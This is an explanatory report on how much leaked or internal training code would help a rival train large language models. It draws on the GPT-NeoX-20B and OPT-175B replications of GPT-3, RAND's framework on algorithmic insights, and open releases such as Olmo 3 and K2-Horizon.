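# Does leaked or internal source code help a competitor train large language models?

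## What a training codebase contains and how its value can be judged

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. After further training, it can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek build these models largely with their own software. A developer's training codebase is all the software it uses to turn raw data into a finished model. Most leading developers keep that code private and treat it as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

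Private code still gets out when employees copy files, hackers break into company systems, staff publish it by accident, or engineers who wrote it go to work for a competitor. People who build models and people who write policy about them disagree about how much a competitor gains. The dispute here is about how much sooner or more cheaply the recipient could train a comparable model. This report leaves aside what leaked code might teach a rival about products or an attacker about security holes.

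### From raw text to a finished model

Most leading developers don't publish their code, but a few groups release fully open models, which means they publish the training code, the training data and the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, trained at sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

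The work starts with the data pipeline, the software and rules that collect, filter, deduplicate and mix training data. The Olmo team wrote one program to process text, another to remove duplicates across trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and recipes that set how much of each source goes into the mix. They started with 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and built a training mix of about 6 trillion, favoring documents that scored well for quality.

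The next part is the model definition, the code that lays out the network, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how each part of a text draws on the other parts. Nearly every current language model is a variant of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and the definition is short compared with the rest of the code. It is accompanied by the hyperparameters, the settings of a run that people choose rather than the model learning them, such as the model's size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

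A single processor would take too long to train a large model, so developers use distributed training, which splits one run across many processors that continually exchange results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, usually splits the work. Data parallelism gives each group of processors a copy of the model and a different batch of text. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix calculations among processors, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different processors. Large runs combine these methods, and the best combination depends on the memory of the chips and the speed of the network between them.

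Training code also has to handle hardware failures. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) over 54 days, and Wan and colleagues cite its figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours at that scale. After a failure, training can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole state of the run that is often terabytes in size. ByteDance's recovery system keeps spare machines warmed up, stores checkpoint copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together, and can save at every step for less than 0.9% extra time. With it, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. Some faults give no warning. In one case, GPUs were computing wrong numbers for one type of data, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the bad machines.

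All of this serves pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then makes the model useful. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, it had three steps: training on worked examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and earns rewards for good answers. The Olmo team ran these steps several times with different settings, and work on the reinforcement learning code made that step four times faster.

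Teams run evaluation code at every stage to learn which experiments worked. Developers try ideas on small models, which cost less to train but often score no better than chance on hard tests. To deal with this, the Olmo team grouped similar tasks, created substitute measures for small models, and dropped tests whose results were mostly noise. They also wrote a program to check for test questions in the training data.

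The cluster software underneath assigns jobs to machines, connects them to storage and monitors the network. Wan and colleagues counted incidents over three months and 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance. GPU software errors made up 36%, and other causes included full disks, network faults and storage failures. Another 17%, or 9,582 incidents, were engineers stopping a job on purpose to change the code or the data. Tuning that works in small tests often works poorly at full scale, so engineers keep rewriting the code during the run. One 1,000-GPU job restarted so often that ten days of training took 28 separate runs. Anyone who copies such a codebase gets only the version from that day, without later changes.

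The whole training sequence for Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research that led to the training recipe, and a rival with stolen code would hope to skip that research.

### What lies outside the code

A training codebase cannot produce a model by itself. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divides an AI company's secrets into its models and the three inputs used to produce them: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

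In her account, the weights are the most valuable thing to steal. A thief who copies a leading model's weights, a file of perhaps several terabytes, immediately has that model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Stealing the training code provides the means to make a model, but the thief still has to make it.

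Training a model with the code also takes data, which is usually stored elsewhere, so a developer can lose it separately. Toner told the senators that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American laboratories. Training also takes computing power, which nobody can copy, and staff who know why the code is written as it is. Much of that is tacit knowledge, the practical kind that people never fully write down.

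### Three views of what a leak is worth

Those who think leaked code is worth little have two quite different reasons for thinking so.

One view is that the knowledge in a training codebase is mostly public already. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, told the podcast host Lex Fridman in *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* that he didn't expect any company to have technology that no other company has, because researchers change jobs so often. He thought budgets and hardware would set companies apart. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute, agreed that ideas flow freely and said the bottleneck was human effort and organizational culture. His institute's Olmo 3 model lends this view some support. It scored close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size on most reasoning tests, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But 32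 billion weights is small by the standards of the leading laboratories, so the result is weak evidence about what they know of training at full scale. Raschka's argument also has a gap, because ideas that spread when researchers change jobs reach the companies that can hire them, which are a much smaller group than the public.

The other reason is lock-in, the idea that private code contains a great deal but very little of it works anywhere else. ByteDance's recovery system, for example, depends on how the company launches jobs, places spare machines and spreads checkpoint copies around its own cluster. A thief with different chips or a different network would have to rebuild much of it, and could start that work from the paper ByteDance published. DeepSeek gave a similar reason for keeping back part of its inference engine, the software that runs a finished model for users. It cited limited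 resources and infrastructure constraints, according to dig.watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech*. That is weak evidence about training code, and companies have other motives for keeping software private. Even when engineers cannot run a competitor's code, they can read it to learn which methods its owners settled on after trying others.

The third view holds that what matters in private code is a few short insights that are new and will work on anyone's machines. Toner told the senators that such secrets often come to a few sentences, perhaps only one, which a thief could take from an internal document or a chat channel, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads between companies and countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he named two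 assets that laboratories must protect, weights and algorithmic secrets, and wrote that they should have started protecting the secrets "yesterday".

An expert reading the leaked files would find familiar methods if the public-knowledge view is right, and years of unfamiliar engineering if the lock-in view is right. Both views imply that a leak helps little, so if a rival obtained a codebase and showed no gain, that would count against the portable-insight view but would not help decide between the other two. Distinguishing those two would require looking at a company that got the files and also hired the engineers who wrote them. The code should then become far more useful if the lock-in view is right, whereas if the public-knowledge view is right, the files should still add nothing beyond the skill the engineers bring.

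Each of the three views could also be true of a different part of the same codebase. Much of a typical model definition is public, and much of the cluster software is specific to the company's own systems. The proportions of a data mix, or a learning-rate schedule that holds up at full scale, could be written down in a few lines.

### Advantage compared with what?

A leak gives the recipient a meaningful advantage if it saves time or computation compared with what the recipient could have done anyway. Let T₀ be the time the recipient would need to train a given model without the leak, and T₁ the time with it, so the leak saves T₀ − T₁. If C₀ and C₁ are the matching amounts of computation, the leak reduces the computation needed by a factor of C₀/C₁. T₁ and C₁ must include the work of reading, adapting and testing the stolen material. T₀ and C₀ must account for what the recipient would have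 learned in the meantime from papers, new hires and its own experiments.

The code's value to a rival depends on how much it saves the rival, regardless of what the owner spent writing it. Suppose a stolen technique halves the computation for a training run, and the rival would have worked it out alone six months later. The rival saves half the computing cost of the runs it starts in those six months, and nothing after that.

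A capable laboratory can already do a lot without leaked code. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives examples of how fast others catch up without a leak. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training computation. Rivals can also train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to do this with its models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computation several times smaller but does not close it.

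Epoch AI puts a lower value on copying ideas. Even a company that understood a competitor's methods on the day of release would need about three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so borrowed ideas have not removed their need to experiment. This is decent evidence about knowledge that spreads through papers, gossip and hiring, but weaker evidence about stolen code, which could contain more of the answers and so replace more of the experiments.

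The value of leaked code depends heavily on who receives it. A team that has never trained a large model has the most to learn, but it can already use Olmo 3's free code, which comes with its data, training logs and a long technical report. Leaked code built for another organization's cluster would probably be no more useful to that team. The team would also be short of computing power, which a leak doesn't provide.

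A close rival already has a codebase, a cluster and people who understand both, so it would be very unlikely to replace its code with another company's. It can use the code to answer questions its engineers are already working on, such as which of two designs worked at full scale. They could test those answers almost immediately. They would also have found many of them on their own before long, so the gain comes quickly but may not last.

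The value of leaked code to a state-backed project is harder to judge. Such a project can pay engineers to adapt foreign code, wait years for results, and combine the code with stolen weights, stolen data and recruits. It may also be shut out of the job market and the conversations through which close rivals keep up, which would make its T₀ long and the leak worth more. Aschenbrenner had this kind of adversary in mind, one willing to go to any length. A shortage of chips may still hold it back. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding China's own chip production.

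### RAND's framework for algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, gives the portable-insight view its most careful basis. The report is mainly about how secrets get out and what it would take to prevent that. It defines algorithmic insights (which many writers, Toner among them, call "algorithmic secrets") as new methods and design know-how that make an AI system materially better, for instance by raising its performance, cutting the resources it needs or making it easier to deploy. The definition covers training, post-training and the running of finished models. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power, as well as public knowledge, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation.

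A training codebase and a company's algorithmic insights therefore only partly overlap. Much of the code is routine, and many insights are in slide decks, chat messages and people's memories. The clause about implementations also matters because it includes large engineering systems, the kind the lock-in view is about, as well as one-sentence tricks.

RAND's framework sorts insights by several properties, and four of them bear on what a thief gains. The most obvious is size, since some insights take a few sentences to explain, while others are complete training systems that need tens of thousands of lines of code. One of RAND's examples of a training discovery is the 2022 "Chinchilla" result. Researchers at DeepMind found that developers could get a better model from the same amount of computation by training a smaller model on more data. Anyone planning a training run could apply that rule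 after hearing it once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Participants in their workshop thought that even the transformer's central mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

An insight's medium is the form it is stored in. The same training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memory, and a thief can target any of them. Code records what a team did, but it often leaves out why the team did it or what it tried first.

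Transferability is how easily an insight carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. The lock-in and portable-insight views can be checked against each part of a codebase. ZeRO, a published method for spreading a training run's memory load across processors, is widely used on many kinds of clusters. Recovery rules tuned to the faults of one company's data center would transfer poorly.

A technique's shelf life depends on how long it stays useful before something better replaces it and how long it takes somebody else to find it. Some insights give an edge for weeks and others for years. The time until somebody else finds the technique is close to T₀ as defined earlier. Outsiders can rarely observe it, because a company that has found the same technique independently has no reason to announce it.

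Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then compare stolen insights with stolen weights, and consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, but only that model, though the thief can modify it. A stolen insight can be applied to every model the thief trains afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that turned text predictors into usable assistants. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have used it to improve every model they trained later.

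A stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, although others might still sell it to someone better equipped or use it to fill one particular gap.

RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Researchers call the saving from a single insight its compute multiplier. At that average pace, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computation would need about 27 months of algorithmic progress to make up the difference. To close that gap, a leak would have to provide more than two years' worth of methods new to the recipient. The estimate covers the whole field, including published methods, so one company's unpublished methods could be worth much more or less than the average suggests.

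Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the protection each level of threat would call for, but they leave each organization to decide which of its insights are sensitive and do not try to measure the loss from any theft. Their evidence came from a literature review and from 20 experts, consulted through written worksheets, interviews and a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one listed AI research among their fields, so the panel was much less qualified to judge how much faster a rival could train with a stolen secret than how the secret might get out.

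## GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-175B: rebuilding GPT-3 without its code

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper gave the design and the main hyperparameters, but OpenAI did not release the weights, the training code or the dataset. Outsiders could use the model only through the company's service.

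Several groups then tried to build a similar model. Two, the volunteer collective EleutherAI and Meta's research arm, published unusually full records of the work. Their models are small and weak by today's standards, but the records are still useful because they show T₀, the time a team took without the owner's code.

### The public code both teams started from

Neither team wrote its training software from scratch. In September 2019 Nvidia published Megatron-LM, the code for an 8-billion-weight model that closely followed GPT-2, including a working version of tensor parallelism for transformers. OpenAI never explained the software that trained GPT-3, so Nvidia researchers had to work out how to train efficiently at that size, and in 2021 they published their results and code. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains when more people can train on them. Microsoft published DeepSpeed, a library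 that includes the ZeRO method for saving memory.

Both teams used Megatron-LM code, as did the developers of several other models, including BLOOM, from the international research project BigScience, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. A graduate student who had rebuilt GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money, a high school student could train such a model. But Sid Black, the lead developer of EleutherAI's model, said Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and slow to work with, though Megatron-LM ran very fast and he was glad to have both. He was speaking to Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the research group Rethink Priorities in 2022.

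### EleutherAI's 20-billion-weight model

EleutherAI opened its GPT-NeoX code repository on December 22, 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In an early description of the project, EleutherAI said it hoped to train and release a 175-billion-weight copy of GPT-3. The model it released in February 2022, about 14 months after opening the repository, had 20 billion weights. A shortage of computing power was a large part of the reason. Google's free program for researchers didn't provide enough, and the cloud company CoreWeave then lent the volunteers GPUs at no charge because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what people who train large models need. Black thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that they could have reached full size with more GPUs.

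*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team fitted the public code to those machines, twelve servers with eight GPUs each. The model was too big for one GPU, so they split each layer's calculations between two GPUs and divided the layers into four groups. One copy of the model then filled exactly one server, so the heaviest traffic stayed inside a server and only the exchange between the twelve copies had to cross the network. The configuration file contains this setup as two numbers, a 2 and a 4, which a thief with different servers would have to change. The file doesn't explain the reasoning behind those numbers, which would work anywhere.

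A proper hyperparameter search would have cost too much, so the GPT-NeoX-20B team used OpenAI's GPT-3 paper as a guide. They used the same batch size as GPT-3 (about 3.15 million tokens per training step) and set the learning rate by interpolating between those of OpenAI's 13-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight models. They thought these settings were almost certainly not the best, since their model design and training data differed from OpenAI's.

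The learning rate also shows what code can add to a paper. The text of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper gives it as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, but the configuration in the appendix lists 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. The configuration is almost certainly right, because the team reduced the rate to a tenth of its starting value by the end of training, and the same file lists a final rate of 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. Anyone who worked from the text alone would have used a learning rate ten times too low.

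The missing GPT-3 code affected the design in at least one way. GPT-3 alternates between two kinds of attention layer, one of which skips some of the connections between words. Black and colleagues used only the full kind, to keep the implementation simple. They also mistakenly applied two separate normalization steps (which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range) where they had meant to share one. They noticed too late to restart training, but the mistake made no difference in later experiments on small models.

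EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, its own collection of 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. It considered the training data the largest unknown when comparing the model with GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than a 13-billion-weight model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four.

They had hoped to include another public model, with 11 billion weights, in the comparison, but could not run it because its published code didn't work. Leaked code is likely to be even harder to run, since its owners never meant to share it.

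### Meta's 175-billion-weight model

Meta had enough GPUs to attempt GPT-3's full size. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) trained a 175-billion-weight model on 992 GPUs, each with twice the memory of EleutherAI's. They combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with Meta's own Fully Sharded Data Parallel, which spreads across GPUs both the weights and the records kept by the optimizer, the code that works out each change to the weights. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports about 17% more speed per GPU than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware. So Meta's engineers could improve on the public tools, and would have needed OpenAI's code less than EleutherAI's volunteers did.

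Zhang and colleagues took most of OPT-175B's hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper, and the random starting values for the weights from an example script in Megatron-LM. Meta then published the training code, metaseq, which they describe as the final authority on many details, because papers omit what their authors consider standard practice or forget to mention.

With no examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks and did worse on three others. With examples, it did worse on average. People who used both models complained that OPT was much worse than the scores suggested. Cottier had counted it as a successful replication, but after hearing the complaints he said he probably wouldn't do so again. Meta's project is therefore a weak measure of T₀ for GPT-3, because its team may have stopped before matching GPT-3's performance.

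### What went wrong in Meta's run

Meta also published the 114-page logbook in which its engineers recorded the run day by day. The university course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote from it. The team had about 1,000 GPUs for three months and was under pressure to keep them busy, since idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

The OPT-175B training run began on November 5, 2021 and ended on January 6, 2022. The reference page *OPT-175B* estimates from the amount of computation and the speed of the GPUs that the run needed about 33 days of computing. It took eight or nine weeks, so the machines did useful work for only an estimated 52% to 59% of that time.

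Hardware caused many of the stops. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines, and they estimate that the job also restarted automatically at least 70 times. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. GPT-3's code could not have kept Meta's GPUs from failing, but good recovery software can greatly reduce the time lost to each failure, as ByteDance later showed on a far larger job.

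The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, also shot up several times. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They learned to pick checkpoints where two indicators looked healthy, one of them the size of the numbers in the model's last layer. Early on, they also lowered the cap on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Because of the repeated adjustments, a plot of the learning rate over the whole run is jagged.

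OpenAI's code might have helped a little here, because it would have contained whatever OpenAI did to keep its run stable. But part of the trouble came from data that OpenAI didn't use. In tests on a 1.3-billion-weight model, Meta's team had found that some sections of the Pile tended to destabilize training, and it left them out. The team also lacked the resources to test which of its changes during the run had mattered, so even a perfect copy of Meta's schedule would show another developer the settings but not the reasons for them.

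Some problems were ordinary software bugs, such as a fault in the tensor-parallelism code that wasted some of the early tuning runs. A tested codebase from someone else would prevent this kind of loss. Other problems came from the change of scale. The team abandoned one full-size attempt, run 11, and started again with different settings. The limits of carrying results over from small experiments are among the topics listed in the abstract of a talk on the project at @Scale, an engineering conference.

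Public code also helped partway through the run. When the engineers switched to a newer version of Megatron-LM, training became faster and the model's activations grew less. They could switch because Nvidia was still improving the code.

### Cottier's estimates

Cottier estimated how much sooner each team would have finished if OpenAI had published more, and how much the published details had already saved them. For each, he gave a best guess and a range he was 90% confident contained the true value.

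| What was or wasn't public | Effect | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | Time saved for EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | Time saved for Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, which OpenAI did publish | Computation saved in copying GPT-3 | 8% | 1% to 20% |
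| GPT-3's hyperparameters, which OpenAI did publish | Time saved for EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, which EleutherAI lacked | Delay for EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

Cottier estimated that having GPT-3's source code would have saved EleutherAI two months, about 15% of the 14 months between the opening of the repository and the release of the model. Since the volunteers wanted to copy GPT-3, he reasoned, the code would have saved a significant part of the time they spent writing their own, certainly more than a month. They would still have had to adapt it to their hardware. A researcher who had trained large models told him that every company's hardware is somewhat different and that training has to be designed around it. Most of the volunteers worked much less than full time, so a full-time paid team would have saved fewer weeks.

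He gave Meta a smaller figure because it had more engineers with more experience, and because its logbook covers only about 11 weeks. The dates of the run allow a rough check. If the run took eight or nine of those weeks, two or three were left for preparation, so GPT-3's code would have had to replace most of that preparation to save two weeks. Any work Meta did before it opened the logbook could add to the saving. To save six weeks, Meta would also have needed a much smoother run. Recovery software as good as ByteDance's would have cut the run to about five weeks, but there is no sign that OpenAI had anything like it in 2020.

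The four-week estimate for data has the least evidence behind it. EleutherAI reported that removing duplicates had taken several days, and Cottier guessed that the whole dataset took at least ten times as long. Meta used part of the Pile, which EleutherAI had already published. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week, but he wasn't sure, because public data sometimes causes more trouble than it saves.

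Cottier guessed that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of a project's total computation. A researcher at an industry laboratory told him it was maybe 10%, and definitely between 1% and 30%. Cottier averaged the two figures, giving the researcher's three times the weight of his own, and got about 16%. He then halved that to reach the 8%, because a team without OpenAI's settings could still have borrowed settings from other published models. For a project that he thought would cost about $6 million in computation, he estimated the saving at $440,000, with a range of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

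An 8% saving makes C₀/C₁ about 1.09, which equals about one month of the field's progress at the pace of algorithmic improvement that RAND cites. Meta's records are consistent with a saving of this size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that side experiments, smaller models and downtime brought the total cost to roughly twice that of the final run, and hyperparameter tuning was only part of the extra.

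These estimates are one careful person's judgements. Nobody has measured them, and no team has trained the same model both with and without the owner's code. The upper end of each time range is at least two and a half times the best guess, and the two-week estimate for Meta is for a model that Cottier later doubted was a real match for GPT-3.

Still, even the upper ends of these estimates are small next to the whole delay. Meta released OPT-175B two years after OpenAI's paper, and its logbook covers 11 weeks of that. Cottier thought that limited access to computing power had held back GPT-3-like models the most, followed by the expertise needed to train them. His largest estimate of time saved was for learning of GPT-3, which requires no code. He guessed that this had sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18, though he couldn't tell whether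 the paper, the excitement that followed or inside knowledge had done it. If the estimate is right, the lesson that a much bigger model would be much better saved strong rivals more time than he thought the code would have saved either team that copied GPT-3.

### Late code and leading developers

Cottier was 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model speeds up the next models from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic by no more than a month. Those companies already had private codebases that did the same job. He expected the code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM to help many academic and independent researchers instead.

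He made an exception for code that contained major efficiency gains new even to a leading developer. He thought such code would have mattered if someone had published it after GPT-3, but he found no strong evidence of this in the cases he studied.

His one-month limit therefore applies poorly to a leak. It concerns old code that its owner has chosen to release, and the owner may have removed the parts that still give it an edge, whereas a thief can take last week's complete version. How much that helps a leading rival depends on whether the code contains efficiency gains that the rival hasn't found. We can't learn this from the GPT-3 copies, because neither team saw OpenAI's code.

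### How far the estimates carry to 2026

Old code is less useful to a newcomer than it once was, because so much more is public. When Meta released metaseq, Zhang and colleagues knew of no other open code that could train a model the size of OPT-175B on Nvidia GPUs without pipeline parallelism. A team today can start from metaseq, GPT-NeoX, Megatron-LM or the complete Olmo 3 release, so GPT-3's original code would save it almost no work.

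Other changes make a leak more valuable. In 2022 the developers of GPT-3-like models almost always published their hyperparameters, so stealing them would have gained a competitor little. Cottier was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less each year, and companies do now treat such details as secrets. A leaked codebase would probably include the configuration files, which contain the kind of settings OpenAI once published in its paper. If 8% of the computation were still the right figure, it would be worth $40 million on a $500 million project, but the share could well be smaller because developers do most of their tuning on small models.

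Larger runs make more of the code specific to one cluster. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about 16 times as many GPUs as OPT-175B, and at the logbook's prices an idle hour on that many would cost about $40,000. Keeping a run going is still a large part of the work. In *Pretraining LLMs*, a lecture for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) planned about 30 minutes on starting a run and 60 on keeping it going, including failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts. The general methods are thus on public slides, and a leak would mostly add one company's tuning. Cottier's estimate of two weeks for a strong team might be too low for a rival with nearly the same hardware and is probably too high for one with different chips.

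His figures leave out post-training, which neither project did. When Zhang and colleagues gave OPT-175B an instruction, it tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out, and they left the fix to future work. A developer now also needs reinforcement learning software that runs the model to produce answers, scores them and updates the weights, all across many machines. The Olmo team's fourfold speedup suggests that a leak of such software could save a rival a lot of time. But that team has published its version, which helps other developers catch up without a leak.

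GPT-NeoX has adopted new techniques later than the rest of the field. In 2024 EleutherAI added support for AMD's GPUs and for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. That September it added preference learning, which is post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. The library is now mainly used by researchers who train their own models from scratch, often to study them, on whatever cluster they can get. EleutherAI used it to train Pythia, a family of models for studying how abilities develop during training.

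Work on the GPT-NeoX library has slowed. Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-neox* page lists 1,885 changes by 130 people over the library's life, but only 73 in the latest year counted, and the last recorded change is dated July 23, 2025. The library still requires one exact revision of DeepSpeed, so even a team that gets the code for free has to recreate part of the setup it was written for.

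## Llama and OLMo: how much of the training process is public

EleutherAI and Meta published their own code after copying GPT-3, and other developers have since published far more. Most of them call their releases open, but the contents differ. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but may keep the training code and data private, while a fully open model comes with all three. A rival gains little by stealing code it could download, so the public-knowledge view depends on how much of a training codebase these releases now include.

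### What Meta released with Llama

Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight family from 2023 to 2025. With each release, Meta supplied the weights under its own license, a model definition a few hundred lines long, and a program for running the finished model. It also published example scripts for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Its long technical reports on the first three generations described the design, many of the hyperparameters and the training runs.

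Meta didn't publish the code it used to pretrain these Llama models, although it had done so for OPT-175B. Its engineers who work on PyTorch, the software library most AI developers build on, released torchtitan, which can pretrain a model with the Llama 3 design. But torchtitan is a separate program and doesn't show how Meta ran its own training.

Meta kept the data private too. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training sets for Llama, Mistral and Gemma were not public and that the developers described them only in broad terms, if at all. Meta gave the most detail about the first Llama, whose training data was about 67% web pages and 33% Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer sites.

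Competitors still learned a lot from these partial releases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes six fully open models with up to 375 billion weights. The team reused work from Meta and Alibaba without needing anyone else's training code. To train on very long texts, it split each text among GPUs with a method from Meta's Llama 3 paper. For three of its models, it copied the depth, width and number of attention heads from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models.

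The K2 team also started from DeepSeek's published batch size, but it still had to run experiments to choose its own. DeepSeek-V3, which had a similar training budget, used about 63 million tokens per training step. The K2 team planned for roughly the same number, then compared it with half that number on small models. It tried nine learning rates for each batch size at three model widths, 54 combinations in all. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by about 3% to 5%, but the gain on text the models hadn't seen was about 1% at most and disappeared at one width. The team chose the smaller batch.

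Meta has since moved away from open weights. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an online service. A newcomer can therefore learn from Llama only what Meta had published by the end of 2025.

### Releases that include the training code

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released fully open models under the OLMo name since 2024. With Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published OLMo-core, the pretraining code, and Open Instruct, the post-training code. The release also contains the data and evaluation programs described earlier, as well as checkpoints from each stage.

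Ai2 says it relies on the public training code for OLMo 2, the previous generation, for its own high-stakes training, whereas another company might publish a tidied copy and keep the working version private. Downloading the OLMo 2 code therefore gives a newcomer roughly what stealing Ai2's internal training code would have.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents its latest release, five much smaller models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 is also publishing the shorter experiments in which it compared designs. These are useful because a finished codebase rarely contains designs its owner tried and dropped, though results from such small models may not hold at full scale.

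K2-Horizon is the release closest in size to the models of leading developers. It consists of 17 code repositories, 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs. Its largest model is a mixture of experts that uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion weights on each token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens.

Developers can announce such releases before all the files are available. The Institute of Foundation Models launched K2-Horizon on September 3, 2026, and its founder told Reuters that researchers could reproduce the results (CNA, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). A day later, Cornelißen (2026) found in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data were still missing. The team's November report lists the pretraining data as released. For the later stages, it provides the pipelines that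 made the data, which anyone can rerun.

Open training code also exists for chips other than Nvidia's. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model that its developers trained entirely on AMD's GPUs. They released the training code, the data mixtures and the configurations for every stage. For a developer with AMD hardware, this release is probably more useful than stolen code for Nvidia chips.

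Nvidia's Nemotron models are between open-weight and fully open. When Nvidia introduced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, it promised to release the weights, the software and recipes for pretraining and post-training, and all the data it had the right to redistribute. A newcomer can follow Nvidia's recipe but must find a substitute for any data Nvidia couldn't redistribute.

### What a newcomer can download

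The table sets these releases against the parts of a training codebase described at the start of the report.

| Part of the codebase | What is public | What is missing or dated |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Olmo 3's processing and deduplication programs, K2-Horizon's pipelines and most of the data behind both | Data that leading developers license or pay people to write |
| Model definition and hyperparameters | Complete for Olmo 3, K2-Horizon and Instella-MoE; definition only for Llama | Designs that leading developers have not published |
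| Distributed training | OLMo-core, K2-Horizon's xLLM, Nvidia's Megatron-LM | Tuning for the largest clusters |
| Recovery from failures | Checkpointing, automatic restarts, the design of K2-Horizon's loss monitor | Faster systems like ByteDance's, which need a matching cluster |
| Post-training | Open Instruct, K2-Horizon's RL360 | Leading developers' practice tasks, and long experience at scale |
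| Evaluation | Olmo 3's and K2-Horizon's test programs | Companies' private tests |
| Cluster software | Slurm, a standard program for assigning jobs to machines | Each owner's own setup |

Every part of the codebase has a working public version, so the public-knowledge view is right that a newcomer no longer needs stolen code to train a model. Most of the missing pieces depend on scale, money or a particular set of machines.

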